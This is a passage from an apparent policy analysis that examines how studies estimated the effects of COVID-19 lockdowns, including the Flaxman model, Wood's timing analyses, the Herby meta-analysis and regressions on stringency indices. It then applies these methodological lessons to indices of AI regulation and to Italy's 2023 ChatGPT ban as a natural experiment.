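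These are different estimands, and each side defends the one it has chosen. The effect of having no lockdown in spring 2020 on deaths by September concerns one policy, while the effect on deaths by the end of 2021 covers everything that Sweden did differently over almost two years, including its responses to the first wave. The longer horizon is closer to what a government cares about, but differences in deaths over that period are much harder to attribute to a lockdown because new variants, vaccines and reopening came in between. A cumulative death count also gives a death in April 2020 the same weight as one in 2022. If lockdowns postponed some deaths by two years, the final count would show no benefit, even though those people would have lived two years longer.

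The abstract of Herby's *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* ends by suggesting that Sweden's low excess mortality over the longer period proves Tegnell "was right all along". That does not follow from the critique. If synthetic control cannot separate the effect of a lockdown from the early spread of the virus, an unadjusted comparison of national totals can't either.

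Herby's preprint estimates that a lockdown would have *added* more than 25 deaths per 100,000 by mid-2021, which was not significant, and about 260 by mid-2023, which he called borderline significant because only one placebo country was more extreme. In the 2026 critique, he includes Sweden among the countries when he calculates such a probability, which would put the 2023 result slightly above 5%. A gap that large could also arise if the donor countries' populations were ageing faster than Sweden's, and Kepp and colleagues warn that excess mortality estimates handle changes in age structure badly. Herby also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the 2023 estimate, because small changes to the matching window would probably alter it.

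## One model fitted to eleven European countries

The Swedish studies compared one country with others that had made a different choice. The best-known estimate of the effect of Europe's lockdowns had almost no such contrast, because ten of the eleven countries it covered locked down. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) fitted one mathematical model to all eleven. They estimated that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81%, and that government measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020. According to *The coronavirus response*, readers had opened the paper 250,000 times by June, and the Belgian state reportedly used it in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

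### From deaths back to infections

The model is built around the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Infections grow while R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Confirmed cases were a bad guide to R because testing kept changing, so Flaxman and colleagues worked from deaths. Leaving out a correction for growing immunity, the model has two parts:

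$$I_t = R_t \sum_{s \ge 1} g_s\, I_{t-s} \qquad\qquad D_t = \varphi \sum_{s \ge 1} \pi_s\, I_{t-s}$$

The first equation gives the new infections on day $t$ as R on that day times the infections of earlier days, weighted by $g_s$, which describes how soon people pass the virus on. The second gives the expected deaths, where $\varphi$ is the share of infections that are fatal and $\pi_s$ is the proportion of those deaths that occur $s$ days after infection. Flaxman and colleagues took $\varphi$, $g$ and $\pi$ from earlier research, then searched for the values of R that best reproduced the recorded deaths.

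Deaths alone aren't enough to estimate a separate R for every day, so the model needs a rule about when R can change. Flaxman and colleagues let it change only on the dates when a government introduced one of five measures: closing schools, banning public events, telling people with symptoms to isolate, encouraging social distancing, or ordering a lockdown. They assumed that each measure had the same proportional effect in every country, except that the last measure a country took could have a different effect there.

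With these rules, average R fell from 3.8 before the measures to 0.66 in early May, a drop of 82%, and R ended below 1 in all eleven countries. The model could isolate an effect only for lockdowns because the other measures came too close together.

Flaxman and colleagues estimated the deaths averted by running the model again with R held at its starting value and subtracting the deaths in the original run. This counterfactual is extreme. The model's own totals, about 129,000 deaths among 12 to 15 million infected people, imply that about one infection in a hundred was fatal. At that rate, the counterfactual's roughly 3.2 million deaths would have required around 300 million infections or more in a population of 375 million, early enough for the victims to die by 4 May. That could happen only if people kept meeting each other as usual as deaths mounted. Flaxman and colleagues called the scenario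 illustrative and said that R would have fallen somewhat without government action, so the scenario overstates the deaths. They also noted that it leaves out the additional patients who would have died in overwhelmed hospitals, which makes it understate them.

### A week of caution before the order

To see what the rule about dates does when people act before their government, consider an invented country, Estmark, where each infected person infects others exactly one week later. R is 3 for three weeks. Then people see frightening pictures from abroad and stay at home, and R falls to 0.8. A week after that, the government orders everyone to stay at home, which changes nothing because they are already doing so.

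| Week | Event | True R | True infections | R in the model | Infections in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 100 | | 100 |
| 1 | | 3 | 300 | 2.16 | 216 |
| 2 | | 3 | 900 | 2.16 | 465 |
| 3 | | 3 | 2,700 | 2.16 | 1,002 |
| 4 | People stay home | 0.8 | 2,160 | 2.16 | 2,160 |
| 5 | Order begins | 0.8 | 1,728 | 0.8 | 1,728 |
| 6 | | 0.8 | 1,382 | 0.8 | 1,382 |

The model in the last two columns can change R only when the order begins. A constant R of 2.16 takes it from 100 infections to 2,160 in four weeks, and an R of 0.8 fits the weeks after that. The order therefore appears to have cut R by 63%, although its true effect was zero. Infections in the model also peak in the week before the order, a week later than they really did. If we remove the order and keep R at 2.16, the model predicts 4,657 infections in week 5 and 10,039 in week 6, so the order appears to have prevented about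 11,600 infections in those two weeks.

The infection counts would show that the model is wrong, since it has 1,002 infections in week 3, when there were 2,700. But researchers saw only deaths, which follow infection at very uneven intervals. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) uses a distribution in which about two-thirds of deaths come between 15 and 37 days after infection, and that spread blurs a difference of one week. A computer fitting Estmark's deaths would choose somewhat different numbers from mine in the table's last columns, but it would still have to put the fall on the date of the order.

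Adding countries doesn't solve this if people became cautious at about the same time everywhere. All eleven governments began acting between 2 and 29 March, and *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* lists nine European lockdowns between 9 and 16 March. Anything else that spread across Europe in those weeks, such as fear of the virus, would look like an effect of the measures.

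The real model was less rigid than the one for Estmark. It could have placed a fall in British transmission when the government advised people to keep their distance, a week before the lockdown. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, gives two reasons why this was unlikely. The model's starting assumptions favoured a few large changes in R over several small ones, and the model required each early measure to work equally well in every country, although governments had introduced the measures in different orders.

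### Sweden's last measure

Only Sweden's data could expose the problem, because R fell below 1 there without a lockdown. Later in 2020, *Nature* published a criticism by researchers, most of them at Swedish universities, who had rerun the original code. They found that the model could reproduce Sweden's deaths only because of the exception for each country's last measure, which in Sweden was a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. By the model's estimate, the ban cut Swedish transmission by 71%, while bans on public events in the other ten countries cut it by less than 2%.

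The critics then changed which Swedish measure counted as the last. Sweden had moved upper secondary schools and universities online but kept primary schools open, so it was debatable whether it had closed its schools. It had also banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March, before the stricter limit of 29 March. Each time, the model assigned most of the fall in R to whichever measure came last. The critics did not doubt that the measures had slowed the virus, but they argued that the data could not show how much each had contributed, lockdown included, and that the 81% came largely from the way the model was built.

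Flaxman and colleagues responded to this kind of doubt in their paper with two checks. First, they let lockdown have a separate effect in each country, and the effect stayed large in all of them. Second, they compared their values of R for early May with estimates made by other methods, and the two agreed. For example, they estimated 0.68 for France, against 0.67 from hospital records, and 0.71 for Germany, against the 0.76 that its public health institute reported from case notifications. The first check keeps the rule about dates, so it can't detect a fall that began earlier. The second is good evidence that R was below 1 by May, but it doesn't show why.

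A limit of 50 people at a gathering seems unlikely to have reduced transmission in Sweden as much as a lockdown did in France. A better explanation is that most Swedes changed their behaviour without an order, as the mobility data that Born and colleagues used also suggest. If so, some of the fall in transmission elsewhere would have happened without an order too.

### Were British infections already falling?

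Britain is close to a real Estmark. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March, asking people to isolate and keep their distance, and announced a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The statistician Simon Wood dropped the rule about dates. He assumed only that the number of fatal infections per day changed smoothly, and looked for the curve that best reproduced the daily deaths. He estimated that fatal infections in the UK were falling substantially before the first full day of lockdown, and that Sweden's started to fall only a day or two after Britain's. He got the same result when he refitted the Flaxman model to English hospital deaths and let R vary smoothly.

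His later paper with colleagues adds a survey in which a random sample of people in England with antibodies reported when their symptoms had started. Those dates put the peak slightly earlier still. Wood and colleagues also applied the method to nine other European countries. Infections peaked when the lockdown began only in Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. This result is weaker than it sounds, because R was clearly below 1 before the first lockdown only in England, Italy and the Netherlands, and was typically around 1 elsewhere.

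They also object to the argument that cases rose in country after country until the lockdown and then fell. Governments lock down as a last resort, while cases are rising, and every wave ends eventually, so this pattern would appear everywhere even if lockdowns did nothing. The objection seems right about the order of events but not about the timing. If waves had often kept growing for two months after a lockdown, we would think lockdowns were less effective.

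However, the timing is hard to establish to within a few days. Wood's method fits a smooth curve, so if a lockdown caused a sudden drop in infections, the method would round it off and place the peak too early. Wood tested this with simulated data in which infections doubled every three days until the lockdown and then collapsed. The method put the peak two to three days before the lockdown instead of one day before. He then used a version that allowed sharper changes around the lockdown date, and concluded that his timing held up. In the published discussion of Wood and colleagues' paper, Paul Birrell, Joel Kandiah and Daniela De Angelis of the Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge reported an error of four to five days in a similar simulation for two English regions.

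The Cambridge group modelled the epidemic for the government in 2020 and held transmission constant until the lockdown. Wood and colleagues complained that this built the conclusion into the model, so the group reanalysed the data and let transmission change earlier. R fell before the lockdown but stayed well above 1 in England as a whole. When the group adopted Wood's distribution of times from infection to death, R dropped below 1 before the lockdown in London but not in the other regions.

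Most of these people now agree that transmission fell a good deal before the lockdown order. In the same discussion, Pieter Streicher and Alex Broadbent pointed out that Imperial College's own estimates had shifted in this direction. The 2020 paper puts R at around 4 in Britain until the lockdown, while a more detailed Imperial model from 2021 puts R at 0.7 in London on the day the government announced the lockdown. It is still unclear whether infections outside London had already begun to fall, and daily death counts may not be precise enough to settle the question.

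Streicher and Broadbent add that a lockdown can't have caused a fall that came before it. That is true of the legal order, but the policy could have had some effect earlier if people anticipated it. By 20 March, people in Britain had seen Italy and Spain lock down, and some may have stayed at home because they expected Britain to do the same.

### The whole response or the legal order

Much of this dispute is about two different effects. One is the effect of everything people and governments did about the virus, compared with carrying on as in February. The other is the effect of the lockdown order, compared with the advice and voluntary caution that would have continued without it.

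The effect of the order and the effect of the whole response can differ greatly. Suppose Estmark's order does work, and lowers R from 0.8 to 0.6 from week 5. There are then 778 infections in week 6. With caution but no order there would have been 1,382, and with neither, 72,900 (ignoring immunity). The whole response prevented about 72,000 infections that week, and the order prevented about 600 of them. Both numbers are correct, and a newspaper could report either as the effect of the lockdown.

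The figure of 3.1 million deaths is an estimate of the first estimand. The conclusion in the Royal Society's 2023 report that strict packages of measures other than drugs and vaccines reduced transmission in some countries also concerns the first. People became more cautious on their own at the same time as those packages arrived, so the finding doesn't show what compulsion added. The synthetic control studies of Sweden tried to estimate the second estimand. The same distinction applies to AI, since some companies adopt safety practices that no law requires.

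Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021), largely the same Imperial team, asked in *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* what would have happened if the three countries had adopted each other's policies. This is a more realistic counterfactual than doing nothing. But a country's policies and its people's caution lower transmission at the same time, and death counts don't show how much each contributed, so it is hard to swap the policies without also swapping the caution.

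The Cambridge group came closer to the second estimand. They held transmission in England at its level just before the lockdown, so their counterfactual includes the caution people had already shown. They estimated that the lockdown prevented 178,000 deaths (interval 124,000 to 236,000). The estimate was only about 2,700 for London and 45,700 for the North-East and Yorkshire. The regions differ mostly because R was already below 1 in London but above 1 in the North-East and Yorkshire, where the counterfactual epidemic keeps growing. The counterfactual also assumes that people in Yorkshire would have become no more careful as their hospitals filled up.

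The one rough check on counterfactuals like this is discouraging. Wood and colleagues recall that an Imperial forecast from early 2020 predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden if the country relied on social distancing short of a lockdown, but fewer than 6,000 people died.

The same confusion affects estimates of the costs. Wood and colleagues put the cost of Britain's measures at over £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output, and argue that each year of life saved cost more than ten times what the health service normally accepts. Nicholas Irons, a statistician at Oxford, objected that they had attributed all of the economic damage to the measures, even though people would have stayed away from shops and workplaces anyway. He cited a study of the United States that found government policies explained only 60% of the fall in employment in spring 2020. An estimate that excludes the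 benefits of voluntary caution from the effects of lockdowns should also exclude its economic costs.

### The inquiry's 23,000 deaths

Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic published its report on political decisions in November 2025. Ireland (2025), *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, reported that the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called the response "too little too late". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's official summary, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, cites modelling that shows approximately 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 if the government had imposed a mandatory lockdown on 16 March or immediately after. The inquiry also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if restrictions of any kind had come sooner, which is closer to Wood's view than the headlines were.

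Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, attributes the modelling to Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College. Ferguson had also worked on the eleven-country study. The source is probably the detailed 2021 model of England. Wood and colleagues describe that model as letting R change course only at selected dates of government action. Johnston reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) complained that the inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality.

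The figure amounts to 48% of first-wave deaths, and it depends on how fast infections grew between 16 and 23 March, which Wood and the modellers disagree about. If infections had been doubling every three days that week, a lockdown one week earlier would have started from a fifth as many infections and prevented about 80% of the deaths. A cut of 48% corresponds to roughly one doubling in that week, so the modellers do not seem to have assumed that the advice of 16 March did nothing. If infections were flat that week, an earlier lockdown would have prevented little more than that week's infections.

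The estimate also assumes that a lockdown on 16 March would have worked as well as the one on 23 March did. Some of the fall in transmission around the later date was probably due to fear, as the death toll rose and other countries closed. Moving the order a week earlier in a model also moves any fall the model attributes to it, including any part that fear caused, but a real government could have moved only the order. An earlier lockdown would very likely have saved thousands of lives, because by nearly every account infections were still growing in much of England on 16 March, but the figure of 23,000 is much less certain than the inquiry's wording suggests.

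## Regressions across many countries, and the dispute over pooling them

Flaxman and colleagues had little to compare because their eleven countries all acted within the same month. Other researchers tried to solve this by adding countries. They scored the strictness of a hundred or more governments' measures each day and regressed deaths on that score. Such a regression estimates how many more or fewer deaths go with one extra point of strictness, holding constant the other factors they measured. In 2022 three economists pooled such studies and concluded that lockdowns had prevented only a few per cent of deaths.

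### Nine kinds of rule in one number

Most of these studies use the stringency index of the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?* (2021) lists its nine components: closures of schools, workplaces and public transport, cancelled public events, limits on gatherings, stay-at-home orders, restrictions on travel within the country and across its borders, and public information campaigns. Each component gets a score between 0 and 100, and the index is the average of the nine. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, give the formula for one component:

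$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{v - 0.5\,(F - f)}{N}$$

Here $v$ is the strictness of the measure on a scale from 0 to $N$. $F$ is 1 if the tracker records whether the measure covered the whole country, and $f$ is 1 if it did. For schools the scale runs from 0 to 3, where 1 means the government recommends closing and 3 means it orders all schools to close. A government that advises every school in the country to close scores 33. A government that closes all schools in a single region scores 100 × 2.5 / 3, or 83, however small the region is.

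Countries with quite different rules can have the same score. Suppose one country closes its schools and workplaces and bans events and gatherings, while another does none of this but orders people to stay at home, stops public transport, and forbids travel within the country and across the border. If both run information campaigns, each has five components at 100 and four at 0, so both score 56. The index also leaves out enforcement, so a curfew with police checkpoints gets the same score as a curfew that everyone ignores.

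Goldhaber-Fiebert (2024), in *Analysis of Potential Biases and Validity of Studies Using Multiverse Approaches*, adds that the tracker records when a government announced a measure, which may not be when anyone carried it out. He also objects to using a national figure where regions have different rules, because epidemics can differ greatly in size even when the average policy is the same. Suppose each half of a country has 100 infections. One half locks down and its R falls to 0.5, while the other does nothing and keeps an R of 2. In another country that starts with the same infections, both halves take half-measures and R is 1.25 everywhere, the average of 2 and 0.5. A perfectly weighted national score would be the same for both countries, but in the fourth round of transmission the first has about 1,606 new infections, nearly all in the half that did nothing, and the second has about 488.

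In *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, the journal version of the pooled analysis, Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024) defend the index as the best available. But they consider it useful only for analysing many countries together, not for comparing how strict two particular countries were.

### Governments tighten when deaths rise

The larger problem is reverse causation. In three invented countries, each point of lockdown stringency prevents 0.5% of the deaths that would otherwise occur, and governments with worse outbreaks choose stricter rules.

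| Country | Deaths per million without measures | Stringency chosen | Deaths per million with measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenmark | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Gorland | 400 | 50 | 300 |
| Halvia | 900 | 80 | 540 |

Halvia's measures prevented 40% of the deaths it would otherwise have had, and Fenmark's prevented 10%. But a researcher sees only the last two columns, and in a regression on those, each extra point of stringency is associated with 7.5 *more* deaths per million.

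In a comment on the pooled analysis, Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf got the same sign from real data. They ran a regression similar to one in a pooled study, with 30,174 observations, and found a small but statistically significant increase in deaths per million as stringency rose. Following each country over time does not remove the problem, because a government also tightens restrictions when its own deaths are rising.

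Researchers therefore compare deaths with how strict policy was some weeks earlier, and the result depends on the delay they choose. Yang and colleagues, whose study is also in the pool, tried delays of 0, 7, 14 and 21 days between policy and deaths. Stricter rules were associated with many more deaths at the three shorter delays and with fewer at 21 days. The 21-day delay is the most credible, but even that is shorter than the average time from infection to death. Lim et al. (2023) instead modelled the feedback itself. They estimated how strongly each of 136 countries responded to its deaths, and found that this responsiveness predicted a significant share of the differences in later mortality.

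### Copying the neighbours

Reverse causation would matter less if governments did not adopt measures in response to their own outbreaks. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted five common measures. Almost 80% of them adopted the same four within two weeks in March 2020, although their outbreaks, hospitals and populations differed greatly. A country's rate of adopting a measure was about 32% higher for each country in its region that had already adopted it. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of when it acted.

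Herby and colleagues use this finding to defend the studies in their pool, arguing that if governments copied their neighbours, deaths were not driving the policies. They add that none of 37 European countries had recorded more than one COVID-19 death per million on the day its stringency score passed 60.

I think this is only a partial answer. The number of deaths on the day a country locked down is weak evidence of what prompted the lockdown, because governments were responding to the deaths they expected after watching Italy. Copying a neighbour's policy is also not close to random assignment, because neighbours' epidemics are related. They share travellers, and fear crosses borders as easily as policy does. A country whose neighbours are all closing their schools probably has both more imported infections and a more frightened public than one whose neighbours are not.

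Copying also removes the variation that the method relies on. When most countries adopt the same rules within a fortnight, early adopters differ from the rest for only a few days, and the effect of so short a difference is hard to detect in death counts. The remaining variation is between strict and slightly less strict lockdowns, plus a few outliers such as Sweden. Conclusions drawn from those outliers depend most on local peculiarities, such as the date of a ski holiday.

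### How the pooled estimate works

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. For theirs, Herby and his co-authors searched databases and found 19,646 studies, of which 32 met their criteria. They could convert the results of 22 of those to a common measure, the percentage change in COVID-19 deaths caused by the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020. Eight of the 22 used the Oxford index, and 14 looked at specific policies such as school closures.

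The estimated reduction in deaths changed a lot in the early versions. The first working paper, from early 2022, put it at 0.2%, according to The Guardian. The May version, *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2022), put it at 3.2% based on the index studies and 10.7% based on the studies of specific measures. The 2024 journal article gives the same two figures, which correspond to 6,000 to 23,000 deaths prevented in Europe and 4,000 to 16,000 in the United States.

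To convert an index study's result into a percentage, the economists compared the average European lockdown, which scored 76 on the index, with a policy of recommendations only, which scored 44. One study had found about 0.2 fewer deaths per million for each point. Over the 32-point difference, that is 6.4 fewer deaths per million, or about 4,800 in Europe, which was 2.8% of the total. The same calculation for the United States gives 2.0%, and the study enters the pool at the average of the two, 2.4%.

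The 3.2% is therefore an estimate of what compulsion added to advice. Hanke, Herby and Jonung (2023), in *U.K. Covid Lockdowns Royal Society Report Exaggerates Effectiveness*, contrast their result with the Royal Society's conclusion that such measures can bring "powerful, effective and prolonged reductions in viral transmission". But that conclusion concerned the whole response, so both findings could be right.

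The economists then averaged the eight results, giving each a weight of one divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the estimate.

| Estimated change in deaths | Standard error (percentage points) | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| −35.3% | 9.1 | 1% |
| −16.9% | 2.8 | 5% |
| −16.3% | 4.5 | 3% |
| −7.5% | 2.0 | 7% |
| −4.0% | 0.4 | 34% |
| −2.4% | 0.6 | 24% |
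| −0.3% | 0.8 | 16% |
| +11.7% | 1.4 | 9% |

Three studies with small effects have three-quarters of the weight in the 3.2% average. The unweighted average of the same eight numbers is 8.9%, and the median is 5.8%. Leaving out the one study that found lockdowns *increased* deaths would raise the weighted average to 4.8%. Chernozhukov and colleagues imitated that study's regression.

Weighting by precision is useful because it reduces the influence of small, noisy studies, which often get published only when they find something large. But a standard error measures only random noise. If a regression gets the sign wrong because governments tighten rules when deaths rise, more data will shrink its standard error and increase its weight without correcting the estimate.

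The eight studies also disagree by far more than chance would explain. The gap between +11.7% and −4.0% is about ten times its standard error. Either some of the studies are biased or they measured different things, so their average does not estimate a common true effect. There may be no common effect. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, modelled transmission in 40 countries and found that similar measures had worked much better in some, such as Switzerland and New Zealand, than in others, such as France and Singapore.

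The 10.7% comes from a different calculation. The economists averaged the estimates for each of nine measures, scaled each average by how much of the time the measure was in force, and multiplied the results together. After scaling, business closures reduced deaths by 6.9%, school closures by 5.7% and stay-at-home orders by 1.4%. Mask mandates had the largest estimated effect, 18.7%, but it came from only three studies, and scaling cut it to 1.9% because the mandates covered so few people that spring. If all nine measures had been in force all the time, the reduction would have been 26.4%.

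Limits on gatherings *raised* deaths by 5.6% in this calculation. The economists suggest that the limits pushed people out of parks and into homes, which is possible. But reverse causation also produces a positive sign, as in the three invented countries. Without that measure, the total would be about 15%.

### What the pool leaves out

Most critics objected to the selection of studies. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a preprint looking at the impact of lockdowns*, said that the report did not significantly advance understanding of which measures had worked. Another scientist quoted there complained that the economists had excluded every study based on the science of disease transmission. Max Geraedts, an epidemiologist at Marburg, called the central claim untenable as stated and said that the selection criteria had excluded many better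 studies, according to the Austrian press agency APA's *Lockdown-Studie von Ökonomen stößt bei Experten auf Skepsis*.

The pool accepts only studies with a difference-in-differences design. That excludes epidemic models, such as Ferguson's forecasts and the eleven-country study, and synthetic control studies, including those of Sweden. Herby and colleagues reply that the epidemic models assume their conclusion, because they attribute to the lockdown any fall in transmission that happened around the same time. This criticism is largely fair for the eleven-country study, as Sweden's data showed. It is less fair as a reason to exclude all epidemic models, since some later ones, like the Cambridge group's, allow transmission to fall before the lockdown.

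The difference-in-differences studies make an equally strong assumption, parallel trends, which is hard to believe of an epidemic. If infections double every week everywhere, a country that starts with 1,000 gains 1,000 in the first week, while a country that starts with 100 gains 100. The economists sorted studies by design, but a study with the approved design can still be bad. They saw no agreed standard for grading quality directly, so they recorded eight features instead, such as whether a study had passed peer review and whether it allowed for a delay between policy and deaths. Weighting by these features as well changed the two estimates only to 3.8% and 11.5%.

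They also excluded studies that looked only at the timing of lockdowns, on the grounds that such studies would exaggerate the effect of an average, badly timed lockdown. This rule does not appear in the protocol they published in advance. They say they left it out by mistake and adopted it in mid-September 2021, more than two months after their first search. They disclosed this themselves, and the rule makes sense if the question is about the average lockdown. But timing could account for most of a lockdown's effect. If a country can halve its deaths by acting a week earlier, an average that excludes this evidence is a poor guide for the next government considering a lockdown.

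Cochrane Austria, part of an international network that reviews medical evidence, rated the 2022 version at high risk of bias, partly because the economists had not properly searched medical databases such as Medline. This objection seems weaker, because the economists also searched Scopus, a large database of journals, and found nothing there that they had not already found through Google Scholar.

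The meta-analysis defines a "lockdown" as any policy with at least one compulsory measure, including a mask mandate. By that definition Sweden had a lockdown, because its limit on gatherings was compulsory. The economists say that their results apply to the average package of measures in spring 2020, so the definition matters more for the headlines than for the estimates. Readers who heard that "lockdowns" had prevented 3.2% of deaths probably thought the figure compared stay-at-home orders with normal life.

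### A hundred and sixty-nine countries

Mader and Rüttenauer left out the first wave, when governments all acted at once. They followed 169 countries from July 2020 to September 2021, when governments introduced and dropped measures at different times. For each of ten measures, they used countries without its strictest form to predict how Covid-19 deaths would have developed in the countries that introduced it, had they not done so. This is a version of synthetic control for many treated places. They adjusted for the other nine measures, vaccination, the weather and earlier case numbers.

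None of the ten measures had a significant and consistent effect on deaths. Deaths began to fall about 30 days after strict stay-at-home orders, and to a lesser degree after workplace closures, but these changes could have been due to chance. Mader and Rüttenauer also applied the method to vaccination to check that it could detect an effect, and it did. In a country of 60 million people, reaching 80 doses per 100 inhabitants prevented about 90 deaths a day from the 45th day onwards.

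The check is a good idea, but vaccines are an easier case. The date a country reached 80 doses per 100 people depended mostly on supply and money, and much less on whether a wave was about to arrive, whereas governments ordered people to stay at home because they could see a wave coming. If deaths would have doubled and the order kept them level, a method that compares them with a level trend will find no effect. Mader and Rüttenauer write that their data cannot rule this out, so the result does not show that the measures failed to prevent exponential growth. Splitting the sample supports their caution. The downturn after stay-at-home orders disappeared among countries that acted when deaths were low and was stronger among those that acted when deaths were high, which suggests that governments used these orders as a last resort.

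### A hundred thousand regressions

Many choices of outcome, delay and period are defensible, so a researcher can often find a specification (one set of these choices) that gives the desired answer. Eran Bendavid of Stanford and Chirag Patel of Harvard tried to remove that freedom by running every combination. Their 2024 paper in *Science Advances* reports 99,736 regressions of epidemic outcomes on 16 kinds of government response in 181 countries. In 42% of them, outcomes improved after stricter measures, and no subset of the models gave results clearly in one direction. They summarised the result for a wider audience in *100,000 models show that not much was learned about stopping the Covid-19*.

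This is useful evidence about the earlier literature. If plausible changes to a regression reverse the sign of its estimate, a confident claim based on one version is unreliable, whether it says school closures saved thousands of lives or cost thousands. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues had likewise warned in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* that such data and models need careful validation before they guide policy.

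The 42% is not evidence that the measures had no effect, however. In the example of Fenmark, Gorland and Halvia, a researcher could use the logarithm of deaths, drop any one country, or count deaths per thousand instead of per million. The slope would be positive in all of these versions, and in a thousand like them, because they all ignore why Halvia had strict rules. They would all be wrong, since the policy prevented 40% of Halvia's deaths.

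Goldhaber-Fiebert made the argument with a simulation of 2,500 models of a policy that helps. About 4% of the models are close to the true causal model, and their estimates show a benefit on average. The rest are confounded, and their estimates show harm on average. By the settings in his code, only about 6% of all the models would show a benefit. Counting models would therefore give the wrong answer, because nearly all of them share the same bias.

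He also found an accidental placebo test in the real results. About 3,000 of the regressions estimate the effect of vaccination policy in 2020, when almost nobody had been offered a vaccine. By 18 December only four countries had delivered more than 10,000 doses. These policies could have had almost no effect, so an unbiased method should have estimated roughly half of them as helpful, but 79% of the estimates came out as harmful. This suggests that the regressions are biased towards finding harm, as one would expect if governments act when things are getting worse.

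The 100,000 tests are also not separate. Several of the outcomes come from the same national death and case reports, and one set of infection estimates was calculated from deaths. Goldhaber-Fiebert compares this to measuring people's heights in metres and then in feet and counting the results as two studies. He also thinks that the delays of two and four weeks between policy and outcome are too short.

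Bendavid and Patel write that their paper estimates associations and not effects, though their commentary describes the models as representing theories about the effects of policy. A spread of results is most informative when someone could defend every specification as an estimate of the effect in question. Meeting that standard requires an argument about causes before running any regressions, and then running far fewer than 100,000.

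### Scores for the strictness of AI rules

With a score for AI rules, an analyst could run the same regressions on investment or adoption instead of deaths. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool already ranks countries on a composite score, a weighted average of dozens of indicators put on a common scale. One indicator is the number of laws mentioning AI that a country has passed, which Stanford's researchers count by searching the legislation of more than a hundred countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence". They do not present the count as a measure of strictness, but counts like this tend to be used that way.

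Counting national AI laws makes the United States look stricter than Germany. According to the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, the United States had passed more AI-related laws since 2016 than any other country. They include the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research, and a 2022 act that provides AI training for officials who buy technology for the government. Neither restricts what a company may build or sell. Germany is subject to the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses outright, but a count of national laws omits it because the German parliament did not pass it. Including it would raise Germany's count by only one.

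An index built like Oxford's, from the content of the rules, would do better, but it would have to count rules from the date they are adopted, apply or become enforceable. Suppose it had three equally weighted components: bans on certain uses, duties on makers of general-purpose models, and duties on high-risk systems. In January 2026 the EU would score 100 if the index counted adopted rules, because it had adopted all three. It would score 67 if the index counted rules that applied, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply, and 33 if it counted enforceable rules, because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties on general-purpose models either. The United States, with no such federal rules, would score 0 in each case, unless the index gave it something for state laws. A regression would treat the gap between 33 and 100 as a difference in policy, although the law is the same.

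An index of statutes would still leave out enforcement. One covering data protection, for instance, would not show the difference in enforcement that GovAI found between the EU and the UK. An index could include fines and investigations, but these also depend on how many companies break the rules, and a regulator whose threats work may never have to issue a fine.

Even a perfect score would not solve the problem of the three invented countries. If governments loosen their rules when their AI companies are struggling, loose rules will go with low investment even if loosening helps. Rerunning the regression with patents or start-ups in place of investment, or with a different year, would reproduce that pattern.

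## Italy's month without ChatGPT

None of the pandemic regressions could fully separate the effect of a rule from a government's reasons for adopting it. A rule adopted for reasons unrelated to the outcome would avoid that problem. Italy came close to having such a rule in the spring of 2023.

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after finding a bug that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. It gave the company 20 days to report the steps it had taken, and warned of a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot without processing its users' data, so on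 31 March it blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses. It let them back in on 28 April, after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control decides, almost at random, who gets the treatment. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the Italian order qualifies. The Garante was enforcing privacy law, not responding to ChatGPT's effects on Italian firms, so reverse causation is unlikely. The press had not reported that a ban was coming, so few people can have changed their behaviour in anticipation. Many Italians were already using ChatGPT, so losing access could affect them. People in neighbouring countries, under the same EU privacy law, kept their access.

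### Three studies of programmers

Programmers were an obvious group to study because many of them store their work on GitHub, a website that records the time and username for every public action. Three papers use difference-in-differences to compare Italian GitHub users with users elsewhere.

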